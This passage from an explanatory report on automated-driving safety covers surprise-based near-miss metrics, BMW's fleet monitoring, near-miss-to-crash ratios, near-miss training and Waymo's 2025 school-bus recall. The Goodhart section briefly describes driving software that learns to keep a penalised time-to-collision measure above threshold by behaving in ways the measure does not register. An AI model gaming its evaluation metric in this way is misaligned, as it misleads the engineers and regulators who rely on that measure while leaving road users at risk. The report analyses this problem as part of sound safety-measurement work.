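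Surprisal has another drawback on real roads. Position is continuous, so engineers must divide the space into cells before they can calculate surprisal. Halving the cells raises every score by about 0.69, even though the traffic has not changed. Residual information avoids this problem because it is a ratio. Antithesis and Bayesian surprise can react sooner than the other measures, since sudden braking changes the forecast before the car's position has changed much.

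The researchers tried all four on two events that Waymo cars had recorded. In one, a car suddenly cut in front of the car next to it, and in the other, a car braked abruptly to a stop during a right turn. Antithesis was zero more of the time than Bayesian surprise, as intended, while surprisal never settled at zero even in calm driving. Comparing events with an older forecast produced higher and earlier peaks, but forecasting further ahead had no consistent effect.

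Dinparastdjadid and colleagues demonstrated their approach on two events chosen because they were surprising, so the results don't provide an estimate of how many false alarms a fleet would generate. They also left open how to filter out irrelevant surprises, such as an unexpected stop on a parallel road. They suggested counting an event as a conflict only if it is both close and surprising. This would exclude the planned overtaking and the deliberate cyclist, but also habitual tailgating, which is dangerous but soon stops registering as surprising when the model's data contain many examples of it.

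Mao (2026) tested the four measures more broadly in a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Comparing Waymo's 'Surprise'-Based Metrics with Classic Surrogate Safety Metrics*. The thesis applied them to cut-ins in a large set of highway recordings, replacing Waymo's learned model with a simple assumption that surrounding cars hold their speed. The surprise measures and a check based on time headway agreed on 941 of the 1,225 events that at least one of them flagged.

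Mao also tested the methods against hand-labelled risky cut-ins, using average precision, which is 1 when a method ranks every risky event above every harmless one. Headway scored 0.982, antithesis 0.949, Bayesian surprise 0.912 and residual information 0.781. On this evidence, headway is the best starting point for finding risky cut-ins, and it is also much easier to compute. Mao concludes that surprise can complement the classic measures but doesn't capture urgency. But the test was hard for the surprise measures, because the risk in a cut-in depends inherently on distance, and the crude forecasts would have made some normal driving look odd.

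*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (Lyu, Fu and Bayen, 2026) uses a learned model but does not test Waymo's formulas. The researchers cut recordings from a 640 m stretch of the US 101 freeway into 28,982 five-second scenes, each containing one car and up to six neighbours. Their model predicted positions with an average error of 1.28 m, and they scored each scene by its largest prediction error. The method found 388 scenes that time to collision and simpler statistics had missed, including some in which a driver braked because another car was drifting sideways.

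Those scenes were unusual, but not necessarily dangerous. The correlation between a scene's anomaly score and its lowest TTC was only −0.24, where −1 would mean that the strangest scenes always had the shortest times. The correlation with harsh closing was 0.31. The researchers also set the assumed share of anomalous scenes to 15% in advance, so the number the algorithm found depends partly on that setting.

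An operator can also use these measures on its own cars. A Waymo researcher told Autonomous Vehicle International that the company wants to measure how often its cars surprise other road users, and then reduce how often it happens. This might catch the confident car that TTC misses. A model trained on careful drivers would give a high surprise score to a car that steered around a stopped school bus instead of waiting. But many human drivers pass school buses illegally, and a model trained on them would give a lower score. If an operator trained the model on its own fleet's recordings after a fault had spread, the score for the faulty behaviour would gradually fall.

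### BMW's round-the-clock review

BMW has publicly described how it monitors a much narrower system, Personal Pilot L3, which went on sale in the 7 Series in 2024. It drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h (37 mph). The driver may look away but must take over when asked. The system does not work in construction zones, at toll plazas, in rain or below 3°C, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It's Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026).

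*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains how BMW estimated the risk before launch by testing parts of the system separately and combining the results in simulation. In one simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect them. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses nobody, the second misses one pedestrian and the third misses two. If the sensors fail independently, the car will miss about 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000. Testing the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure, a hundred times as many encounters.

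The true risk is higher if one cause, such as low sun, can disable two sensors at once, as with the two computers in Koopman's example. Like Koopman and Wagner, Werling and colleagues want the manufacturer to keep looking for overlooked hazards after launch. They add that the mix of hazards may change over time, perhaps because of the automated cars themselves.

In their account, a dedicated team works around the clock to analyse every minimal-risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet. If unexpected clusters appear in a region or on a stretch of road, preset criteria require BMW to shut the system down there immediately. The FAA had no such threshold at Reagan National and imposed no restriction despite years of close encounters.

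The criteria need to be chosen carefully, and Werling and colleagues give no figures for them. Suppose a stretch of road normally sees one such manoeuvre every ten weeks, and a company closes the stretch to the system after three in one week. The chance of three or more in a given week is about 1 in 6,500, so a company watching 10,000 similar stretches would close one or two every week because of chance alone. It could accept the occasional needless closure, which would only inconvenience customers, or wait for a fourth event and leave a real fault in service for longer.

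Werling and colleagues briefly report that all parameters show BMW's system operating within expected norms. They do not publish the number of manoeuvres, the distance driven or any closures, so outsiders cannot check the claim. They also include the monitoring team in one of their worked examples, but warn that they sacrificed some realism in the examples for clarity.

Reviewing every minimal-risk manoeuvre is thorough, but it covers only one trigger. If the car issues a takeover request and the driver responds in time, there may be no manoeuvre to review, even though the driver's quick reaction may have prevented a crash. If the car misinterprets the road and does not detect the error, it issues no request. The low speed and narrow operating conditions limit the harm from such errors, but BMW would need more triggers for a system that drove through cities.

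Fleet data can also improve the design. Werling and colleagues describe a hazard in which something enters the car's lane and the car detects it too late. Simulation showed that the risk depended mainly on the car's own speed, but a lower speed limit would have made the system available too rarely to be useful. Engineers couldn't shorten the filtering of sensor signals either, because the car would then brake for things that weren't there. Fleet data linked the intrusions to congestion in the next lane, so the engineers limited how much faster the car could go than the traffic beside it.

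BMW dropped the Level 3 option from the 7 Series in 2026, saying that too few customers bought it to make it profitable. It had not brought the option back by November, though development continued, according to *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026). *BMW streicht Level 3 im 7er zur Modellpflege*, in auto motor und sport, reports that the system requires costly sensors and computers as well as extensive validation and monitoring. A monitoring team that works day and night costs about the same for a few hundred cars as for many thousands, so the cost per car is high when few customers buy the option.

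### From an event to a test

Triggers soon flag more events than people can review. Suppose one trip in 10,000 contains a real near-miss, and a trigger flags 90% of these but also 1% of harmless trips. Reviewers will see about 110 false alarms for every real event. Requiring two triggers would cut the false alarms but discard events that only one trigger can detect. A sensible operator would rank the events and review the worst first, along with a random sample of the rest to find near-misses that were ranked too low.

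Ranking should account for both how often an event happens and how much harm it could do. Werling and colleagues point out that a 10% cut in risk in the most hazardous scenario can matter more than a 90% cut in a harmless one. The outcome of a near-miss is a poor guide to how much harm it could have done, so engineers replay the event in simulation with different timing, a method called counterfactual replay.

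The car that was 20 m away and closing at 10 m/s is an example. We assume it can brake at 8 m/s², roughly the limit on a dry road, and we then delay the start of braking.

| Delay before braking | Gap left | Braking needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 m | 2.5 m/s² | No contact |
| 1 second | 10 m | 5 m/s² | No contact |
| 1.5 seconds | 5 m | 10 m/s² | Impact at 4.5 m/s (10 mph) |
| 1.75 seconds | 2.5 m | 20 m/s² | Impact at 7.7 m/s (17 mph) |

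If the real car braked after one second, it was less than half a second from a collision. An engineer would run many variations, weight them by how likely each delay is, and estimate how often the event would end in injury. The same method works when the danger depends on someone else's timing. If a car drove past a school bus on a clear road, the simulation could have a child step out at different moments.

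Waymo has used replay for years. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) includes simulated collisions based on real events in which no collision occurred. Several involve another driver who failed to give way, for example by running a stop sign. In one, the simulated Waymo slowed by 23 mph and began to swerve before the impact. Analysts can use the simulated impact speed and angle to estimate injuries, which they can't do from a count of near-misses.

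Replay results depend on the assumptions about how other people behave. If a simulated cyclist never reacts to the car, too many replays will end in a crash, and if the cyclist always brakes in time, the event will look harmless. Changing the timing also cannot reveal a hazard that is missing from the simulation. For example, if the simulator treats deep water as dry road, the replays will not show that driving through it is dangerous.

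In *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025) use a related technique to search recordings for useful scenes. They change one road user's motion and measure how much the predictions for everyone else shift. The surprise potential of a scene s is D(F(s), F(G(s))), where G makes the change, F predicts everyone's movements and D measures the distance between the two predictions. A change that would make little difference on an empty road would affect several drivers in a tight merge.

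To test the measure, the researchers asked people which of two scenes was more interactive, then trained a model on the answers to rank a public set of driving recordings. The best version of the measure had a correlation above 0.82 with that ranking. Less than 10% of the scenes involved much interaction, so picking them out avoids a lot of testing on uneventful driving. But a high score only means that the people in a scene depend on each other, so a busy merge that everyone handles well also scores highly.

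After engineers confirm a problem, they need to know how often it has happened before. They can easily search old logs for an event with a simple signature, such as a car moving while a bus's stop arm is out, if the software recorded the stop arm. Otherwise, they can group events by their pattern of movement. Lyu and colleagues sorted their anomalies into four types, including unstable following and sudden braking or acceleration.

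Engineers can use language and vision models to search for near-misses by description. *Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making* (2025) gives a language model a written account of a near-miss and a list of risk categories, such as a conflict with an oncoming vehicle or a pedestrian. The model has to classify the event, infer missing details and choose the best response for the car. Such labels would let an engineer search thousands of reports. However, categories like these describe conflicts between road users, so a car driving into floodwater would not fit any of them.

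Letting a model infer details in an investigation is risky because it may add a pedestrian who was never there. *AgenticConflictLens* (2026) is about extracting verifiable evidence of conflicts from long traffic videos. An operator can get some of the same protection by having the model timestamp each event it reports, so that a person can check the recording and recalculate the distances and speeds.

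Comparing two different searches can help estimate how many cases both missed, and ecologists count animals in the same way. Suppose a search of written reports finds 40 cases, a search by movement finds 30, and 20 cases appear on both lists. The movement search found 20 of the 40 cases in the written reports, or half. If the two searches are independent, it probably found about half of all cases, so its 30 cases imply a total of about 60. The lists contain 50 different cases, so about ten are still missing. If both searches tend to miss the same cases, the true number is higher.

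Finally, engineers turn the event into a test for future software. Waymo's *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one such programme, as does an SAE paper of the same name (2026). Waymo puts its software into simulated and staged conflicts and compares it with a model of an attentive human driver. The model's reaction time comes from Waymo's related research on surprise. The model responds sooner when surprising evidence builds up faster, such as when a car suddenly swerves rather than slowly drifts.

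This gives engineers a fairer standard than demanding that the car avoid every crash, since some are unavoidable. But the programme covers urgent conflicts that other road users start, whereas in a school-bus test nobody threatens the car, and it passes the test by staying still. Engineers would also need to vary the bus's angle, the traffic and the length of the stop, and withhold some versions from the developers writing the fix. Otherwise the software might pass only because the developers had tuned it to the one recording they had.

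## What near-misses predict and what they can teach a driving system

An operator that studies near-misses assumes that they have the same causes as crashes. Koopman and Wagner base their case for early deployment on this assumption, which BMW's monitoring team shares. Safety engineers have argued about it since the 1930s.

### Heinrich's ratio

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers insurance company, estimated that of 330 accidents of the same kind, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many concluded that reducing the harmless accidents at the base would also reduce major injuries. In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked in insurance, analysed about 1.75 million accident reports and found 600 harmless incidents, 30 cases of property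 damage and 10 minor injuries for each serious injury.

The safety consultant Fred Manuele became the best-known critic of the triangle. Heinrich's original files no longer exist, so nobody can check the ratio. Manuele also pointed to American workers' compensation data from around 2000, in which claims below $2,000 fell by 34% while claims above $50,000 fell by only 7%. If minor and major accidents had the same causes in the same proportions, both should have fallen by about the same percentage.

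After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for a sign that its refining processes were safe. Measures that reduce falls and cuts, such as handrails and gloves, don't prevent operators from overfilling a tower with flammable liquid.

The same thing can happen in a fleet of cars. Suppose that each year the cars brake late 1,000 times and fail to detect an obstacle twice, and that one event of each kind ends in a crash. The fleet then has 1,000 near-misses and two crashes a year. If engineers halved the late braking, near-misses would fall by about half but crashes by only a quarter. If they instead eliminated the detection failures, crashes would fall by half, with only one fewer near-miss.

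Heinrich's own wording, "of the same kind", avoids much of this problem. Near-misses from late braking may be quite useful for predicting crashes from late braking. It is a mistake to add up every kind of event and expect the total to predict the worst ones.

### Near-crashes in instrumented cars

Antonsson quotes John Hayward, who devised the time-to-collision measure, as expecting near-misses at a location to match the pattern of accidents there. Antonsson calls near-misses proven predictors, but leaves the evidence that Streetscope's own measure tracks real collisions to a future publication.

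For the 100-Car study, researchers at Virginia Tech fitted about 100 cars with cameras and sensors and recorded roughly two million miles of ordinary driving. They had full data on 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes, or about 11 near-crashes for every crash. Antonsson reports a much higher ratio, 30 to 1. The difference may come from what each count includes, since many of the 69 crashes were scrapes too minor for anyone to call the police.

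The ratio of near-crashes to crashes also varied greatly between kinds of event. Drivers had 380 near-crashes and 15 crashes with a vehicle ahead of them, or about 25 near-crashes for each crash. In single-vehicle events, such as running off the road, they had 48 near-crashes and 24 crashes, or two for each crash. Counting only near-crashes would therefore make the vehicle ahead look like about eight times as big a problem as single-vehicle events, even though drivers had more single-vehicle crashes.

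Feng Guo and colleagues at Virginia Tech used this data in 2010 to test whether near-crashes could stand in for crashes. They compared what led up to each kind of event and how drivers reacted, and found no evidence that the causes differed. The frequencies of crashes and near-crashes were also strongly related. Because near-crashes were much more common, they gave more precise estimates of how much each factor raised risk, but those estimates were too low.

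One likely reason the estimates are low is that a near-crash usually requires a driver to recover in time. A driver who glances at a phone and looks up in time has a near-crash, while one who has fallen asleep is more likely to crash. Near-crashes therefore under-represent some of the most dangerous conditions, those that make recovery impossible.

Ronald Knipling, a truck safety specialist, made a harsher criticism in a 2015 paper, *Naturalistic Driving Events: No Harm, No Foul, No Validity*. He argued that the mix of events researchers capture this way looks little like the mix of crashes that seriously hurt people. The 100-Car data contains too few serious crashes to settle the question. It supports using near-crashes as a guide to ordinary collisions of the same kind, but it is much weaker evidence about deaths.

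All of this concerns human drivers, and driverless cars crash differently. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Per mile, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. If human drivers rear-end others about as often as they are rear-ended, a Waymo is rear-ended nearly seven times for each time it rear-ends another vehicle. A ratio of near-misses to crashes measured on human drivers would therefore give the wrong crash prediction for such a fleet, even if its engineers defined near-misses the same way.

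### Estimating crashes with extreme value theory

Some researchers skip the fixed ratio and estimate crashes from how close the near-misses were. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics with which hydrologists estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. One common version has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of closeness that has a known value in a collision. With post-encroachment time, the gap between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, a collision means zero.
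2. Set a threshold, such as one second, and keep only the encounters below it. For each, calculate y, the amount by which it beat the threshold. A gap of 0.7 seconds gives y = 0.3, and a collision gives y = 1.
3. Fit a curve to those values. The chance that a close encounter exceeds y is (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets the scale and ξ controls how quickly the extremes thin out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).
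4. Read off the chance at y = 1 and multiply it by the number of close encounters. The result is the expected number of crashes.

Mathematicians proved in the 1970s that the far end of many distributions approaches this curve, much as averages approach the bell curve. This result lets an analyst extend the curve from the far end of the data to values nobody has observed.

The extension is delicate. Suppose a junction has 200 encounters a month with gaps under one second, and σ is 0.15 seconds.

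| Shape ξ | Chance that a close encounter is a collision | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 in 59,000 | One every 25 years |
| 0 | 1 in 790 | 3 a year |
| +0.1 | 1 in 165 | 15 a year |

One month of data would barely be enough to distinguish these three shapes. At ξ = −0.2 the curve stops at 0.75 seconds, so the method would predict that no gap ever falls below 0.25 seconds and that nobody will crash there.

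In a 2006 paper, Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko tested the approach on right-angle crashes at 12 junctions with traffic lights. They measured gaps from video and compared the estimates with each junction's crash history. At seven of the 12, the estimate fell within the confidence interval from the crash records. An accurate method's estimates should fall within nearly all 12 intervals. Songchitruksa and Tarko called the relationship promising but reported that the estimates varied widely, and concluded that analysts would need to observe each junction for much longer.

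Seven out of 12 is good enough to help a city decide which junctions to inspect first, but far from good enough for a company to claim a particular crash rate for its cars. In 2017 Daniel Åsljung and colleagues in Sweden studied how to use the theory to validate automated vehicles and found that the results depended heavily on which measure of closeness they chose.

The equivalent check on a robotaxi fleet would compare near-misses with crashes from the same streets and software. Waymo publishes its crashes and mileage but not a count of near-misses, so outsiders can't make this comparison. Waymo could, and its 271 million miles should include enough minor crashes for a first attempt.

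### When the indicator becomes a target

Even a good indicator can stop working once people try to improve its value. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 when writing about monetary policy.

Suppose a fleet brakes hard 100 times a month, 90 times for hazards that aren't there and ten times for real ones. Engineers then make the software wait for stronger evidence before braking. The fleet now brakes hard 17 times a month, nine times for imaginary hazards and eight times for real ones. Hard braking has fallen by 83% and passengers are more comfortable, but twice a month a car brakes too late for a real hazard. Uber built a one-second delay into its cars for a similar reason.

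A company can lower its near-miss rate without cheating and without making its cars safer. It might add quiet suburban miles, or raise a threshold from 0.4 g to 0.5 g for sound technical reasons. Training can also lower the rate. If engineers penalise software whenever the time to collision falls below two seconds, the software will learn to stay above two seconds, possibly by behaving in some other way that the measure doesn't register. The engineers then need a different measure to find out whether the car is safer.

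Varying the traffic in a test makes the test harder to game, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). University of Michigan researchers put an automated vehicle through about 3,500 simulated laps of a route at Mcity, the university's test facility, in changing traffic. The laps took 936 hours of computing, and each ended when the vehicle finished or crashed. An operator has a harder job because its indicators come from real streets, where it can't choose the traffic. It can still withhold some indicators from the engineers who tune the software, and check whether crashes fall when near-misses do.

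### Crashes with no close call first

Human drivers' near-misses come largely from variation in their driving. The same driver brakes a little late on many days and much too late on one, so close calls range in severity all the way up to a crash. Extreme value theory relies on this continuous range.

A built-in software fault may produce the same error every time, with no gradual progression from safe driving to a crash. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes tests of four openly available driving systems. When one of them, LGSVL, planned to wait for an approaching vehicle at a yield sign, it always drove into the crossing zone to wait, at all four speeds for which the paper reports the fault. The same manoeuvre would look harmless with no traffic coming, but with traffic, whether it became a near-miss or a crash would depend mostly on the other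 driver.

Speed can also remove the warning. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models a car that sometimes fails to perceive a hazard. In several of the experiments, a failure could lead only to a serious accident, so the probability of a minor accident stayed at zero however long the car drove. This was an assumption of the model, so it doesn't show how often real cars fail this way. But if they did, Heinrich's triangle would have no base, and a manager who waited for minor accidents would get no warning before someone was badly hurt.

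Henry Liu, the engineering professor who directs Mcity, has estimated that about 95% of the situations in which autonomous vehicles disengage or have accidents are routine for people. If he is right, a list of human drivers' near-crashes will leave out many of the situations the software handles badly.

Built-in faults have one advantage for investigators because they repeat. An engineer who sees the car creep into an empty crossing once can reproduce it in a simulator the same afternoon. Operators therefore have a reason to log surprises as well as near-misses, since creeping into an empty crossing doesn't count as a near-miss when nobody is close to the car.

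### Why crashes alone teach software little

Near-misses may also be useful for training, whether or not they predict crashes well. A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its internal settings. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, works out how each one would change the settings, and averages the results. That average estimates the gradient, the direction in which the settings should change.

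Most driving contains nothing dangerous, so most examples add only noise to what a program learns about safety. Liu and Feng (2024) quantified this noise in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. The program estimates how to adjust itself by averaging the adjustments from a batch of examples, some ordinary and some critical. If the adjustments from ordinary examples cancel out on average, the program can replace each of them with zero, which makes the estimate less noisy without changing its expected value.

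If critical examples make up a share 10^(−r) of the data, and their adjustments are typically about as large as the others, the variance using all the data is at least 10^r times the variance using critical examples alone. If one example in a million is critical, r is 6 and the variance is at least a million times greater. The problem gets worse as the software gets safer, because there are fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

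The two assumptions are reasonable early in training, when the network's settings are close to random. They are more doubtful later, because ordinary driving also teaches a car to stay in its lane. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold exactly, and that deciding which examples are critical is the difficult part.

A program that counts only crashes as critical discards near-misses along with ordinary driving. This removes information as well as noise, because near-misses don't cancel out and they contain the steering and braking that only just worked.

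Crashes are also a poor training signal when every attempt fails. Suppose a training program runs the same scene eight times, scores each run 1 for avoiding a crash and 0 for crashing, and compares each score with the average. If all eight runs crash, every score equals the average, so the scores don't show which run came closest to succeeding. If one run avoids the crash, its score is 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the program can reinforce what that run did differently.

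*Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that this happened while training a model to answer questions about driving scenes. The program compared eight answers to each question and scored each as right or wrong. By the end of 500 training steps, all eight answers in every group received the same score, and learning stopped. The paper suggests using scores with more gradations and giving extra weight to questions about hazards.

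In *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the first idea to driving. They designed scores that still distinguish better from worse after a collision, and trained the surrounding cars to create near-misses. The automated car trained together with the surrounding cars, so the situations became harder as it improved. In three kinds of test, the method produced scenes closer to near-misses, and both the automated car and the surrounding cars became more capable.

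Crash data can still be valuable. Many driving systems learn by imitating recorded human driving, which makes crashes bad examples to learn from. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration*, addressed this by scoring safety directly during training and generating collision scenes from written descriptions. Their system planned 56% better than earlier ones in collision-prone scenes, with no loss in ordinary driving. So part of the weakness of crash data comes from how engineers train on it.

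### The Michigan experiment

In 2026 a team led by the University of Michigan published an experiment in Nature Communications that combined near-misses with failures. Liu explains the motive in the university's announcement, Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*. Engineers find a problem and train the software on variations of it, but later another side of the same problem or an entirely new one appears. Liu calls this the seesaw problem, and it resembles Koopman's worry that retraining may not remove a fault.

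Engineers could design a new network, which is slow and expensive, or change the training data. Their instinct is to add many crashes to the data. The Michigan team added near-misses, which Liu says occur a thousand times as often as crashes in simulated testing. That ratio depends on the simulator and on how the team defines a near-miss. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports nine collisions and ten near-misses in 300 runs of a simulator steered towards failures of an automated truck.

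How a team selects near-misses matters as much as how many it has. The team generated them in simulation and gave them priority in training, according to CCAT's *Self-driving cars*, a summary from the university's transport research centre. Liu describes a near-miss simply as a dangerous situation that the vehicle got through without crashing. Neither announcement gives a cut-off for how close the vehicle had to come. Other researchers have used quite different rules:

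- The truck researchers counted a run as a near-miss if time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds.
- *SafeAug* (2025) selects the events with the hardest braking.
- *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) cuts out the seconds around a simulated near-miss and varies them to see whether they turn into failures. This comes closest to testing whether a near-miss and a crash share a cause.

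The Michigan group's earlier work suggests how to do such training efficiently. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from simulated drives and joined up the critical ones, so the network trained almost entirely on dangerous situations. In 2023 they used this method to train the surrounding traffic to challenge a car. They then tested a real car on a track among virtual vehicles, so it could encounter a dangerous driver without anyone getting hurt. According to Michigan Engineering, the university's use of AI helped cut the miles needed for testing by 99.9%. This makes testing cheaper but doesn't make a car safer.

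In the new experiment at Mcity, the team's approach improved the vehicle's "safety performance" by 90%, according to Michigan Engineering's announcement. A photo caption in the same announcement gives the figure as "up to 90%". The announcement doesn't define safety performance or name the baseline, so it's unclear what the figure means.

If the baseline was the same vehicle before the extra training, the 90% combines the effect of near-misses with the effect of more training on failures. To isolate the near-misses, the team would have to compare two copies of the software after equal amounts of training, one on failures alone and one on failures plus near-misses. *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula* (2023) includes such a comparison, in which one version of the software trains only on scenes it has failed. Liu says that training works better with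 both kinds of data than with crashes alone, but gives no separate number for the improvement.

The system's starting crash rate matters too. When Michigan researchers tested Autoware, an openly available driving system, it passed six of 14 scenarios and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Even after a 90% cut, it would crash about 100 times as often as people do. The same training might achieve much less for a system like Waymo's, which already crashes less often than people, because engineers have fixed the easy faults.

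A percentage improvement is also less certain when it is based on few crashes. If a vehicle crashed 20 times before training and twice in an equal test afterwards, the improvement would be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 59% to 99%. With 200 crashes before and 20 after, the improvement would be the same, but the interval would run from 84% to 94%.

A simulator can be realistic enough for such results to be meaningful. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Michigan researchers simulated human traffic at one roundabout and got 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 in real traffic. The types and severity of the simulated crashes also matched five years of police reports. However, one roundabout with human drivers is a narrow test, and a public street contains much more than moving cars. The US National Science Foundation explains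 in *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing* that the researchers focused their earlier method on moving objects and road layout, and that they could extend it to weather.

Training on near-misses between vehicles would not obviously teach a car to stay out of floodwater or wait behind a school bus, since it can get both wrong without nearly hitting another vehicle. A track test also cannot show whether retraining still fixes one kind of fault while making another worse, because the next fault may occur in a situation that nobody tested on the track. An operator could find out by releasing the retrained software to a small part of its fleet and counting surprises, including kinds that were not used in the training.

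## Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025–2026

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. The company found a fault, repaired it and issued a recall, but its cars kept passing stopped buses through the winter. A year later, NHTSA was still investigating why.

### From the release to the recall

The fault began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which also caused the 5 mph case. The release changed how cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on, even though a bus that is loading children isn't about to move.

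Waymo's NHTSA recall filing, 25E084, describes how the company found and fixed the fault. The table shows this account alongside what schools and regulators were doing at the time.

| Date (2025) | Waymo | Schools and regulators |
|---|---|---|
| May | Runs earlier software | Atlanta's schools record their first violation |
| Mid-September | Puts the August release into wide use | Austin's bus cameras have been running since term began on 19 August |
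| 22 September | Field monitoring picks up the first event later traced to the fault | Someone films a Waymo driving around a bus in Atlanta |
| October | Engineers study a rise in such events and find the cause | NHTSA opens its inquiry on the 17th; Austin's schools write to Waymo on the 29th |
| 30 October | Field Safety Committee orders a software change | |
| 5–17 November | Updates the fleet in stages | Austin's cameras record more violations |
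| 20 November | Asks to meet Austin's school leaders | Austin's schools count 19 violations and ask Waymo to stop driving at school hours |
| 2 December | Safety Board decides on a recall | Austin has issued its 20th citation |

Waymo's filing and NHTSA may be describing different events on 22 September. The car in Waymo's filing slowed to 5 mph and carried on, while NHTSA said the Atlanta car stopped before continuing.

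In October, engineers studied an increase in how often cars passed stopped school buses, which implies that some cars were already doing so before the increase. The engineers had found one reason for the increase, and removing it would at best return the rate to its earlier level.

Waymo took 38 days from the first known event to decide to change the software, and another 18 to update every car. That is quick for a vehicle recall but slow for a fleet that meets thousands of school buses a week, and the cars kept driving during school hours throughout this period.

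### Two committees

Waymo's public filings describe its two safety committees only by reporting their decisions, but the division of work is fairly clear. The Field Safety Committee decides what to do about cars already on the road. On 30 October it ordered a hotfix, a software change released ahead of the normal schedule.

The Safety Board decides whether a problem calls for a recall, as it did for the school buses on 2 December.

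A later filing with NHTSA (2026), about freeway construction zones, follows the same pattern. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until engineers understood the causes. The Safety Board asked for more data, then decided on a recall a week later.

The Field Safety Committee can restrict the fleet before a repair is available. Waymo did not mention any such restriction in its account of the school-bus recall. Every affected car already had the new software, so the recall's main effect was legal. Waymo had formally told NHTSA what the defect was and when it had fixed it, which gave the agency a claim to check.

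### What the schools found

Austin's school district put cameras on all its buses in 2016 to catch drivers who pass them. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* explains that a contractor's software flags possible violations, the contractor's staff filter the clips, and the district's police decide whether to mail the vehicle's owner a citation. The system was built for human drivers, but it gave the district a record of Waymo's behaviour that didn't depend on Waymo.

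By late October the cameras had recorded 12 violations by Waymo cars. On 29 October the district asked the company to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines and fix the problem. Waymo replied on 5 November that it had made "certain software updates", according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The district's letter arrived one day before the Field Safety Committee ordered the hotfix, but Waymo's engineers had been working on the problem that month, so it's unclear how much the letter contributed to that decision.

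The district's lawyers wrote again on 20 November. They counted 19 violations, an average of 1.5 a week, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). Five happened after Waymo's 5 November reassurance, including the one in which a student was still in the road. The lawyers concluded that the updates were not working.

That conclusion was premature. Waymo began updating the fleet on 5 November and finished on the 17th. The last of the 19 violations was on the 14th, so all five cars could still have been running the old software. Waymo knew which version each car had and could have settled the question.

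The violations that followed are much better evidence. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that Austin had issued a 20th citation by 1 December. Austin's cameras recorded more violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reported that in the 19 December video, a Waymo slowed but did not fully stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. Another violation on 14 January involved a bus on a special-needs route. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported a total of 25 by March, so six had come after the repair.

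The Austin figures show that the hotfix did not end the violations, but they can't show on their own that it reduced them. Cameras recorded six violations between 17 November and 14 January. If Austin's schools were open for about six of those eight weeks, the earlier average of 1.5 a week would have produced nine. Even if nothing had changed, a count of six or fewer would occur by chance about one time in five. Waymo may have been driving more in Austin by then, in which case the improvement per encounter was greater than these counts suggest.

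### Cases the recall did not explain

A second problem is that Waymo's August release cannot have caused a violation in Atlanta in May. Waymo told NHTSA that the faulty behaviour appeared only with that release, but the city's schools reported six violations between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In at least three of the six, the car crossed a double yellow line to get around the bus.

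Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. By mid-November the two districts had recorded a total of 25 violations. More than half had some other cause, or Waymo had not linked them to the fault.

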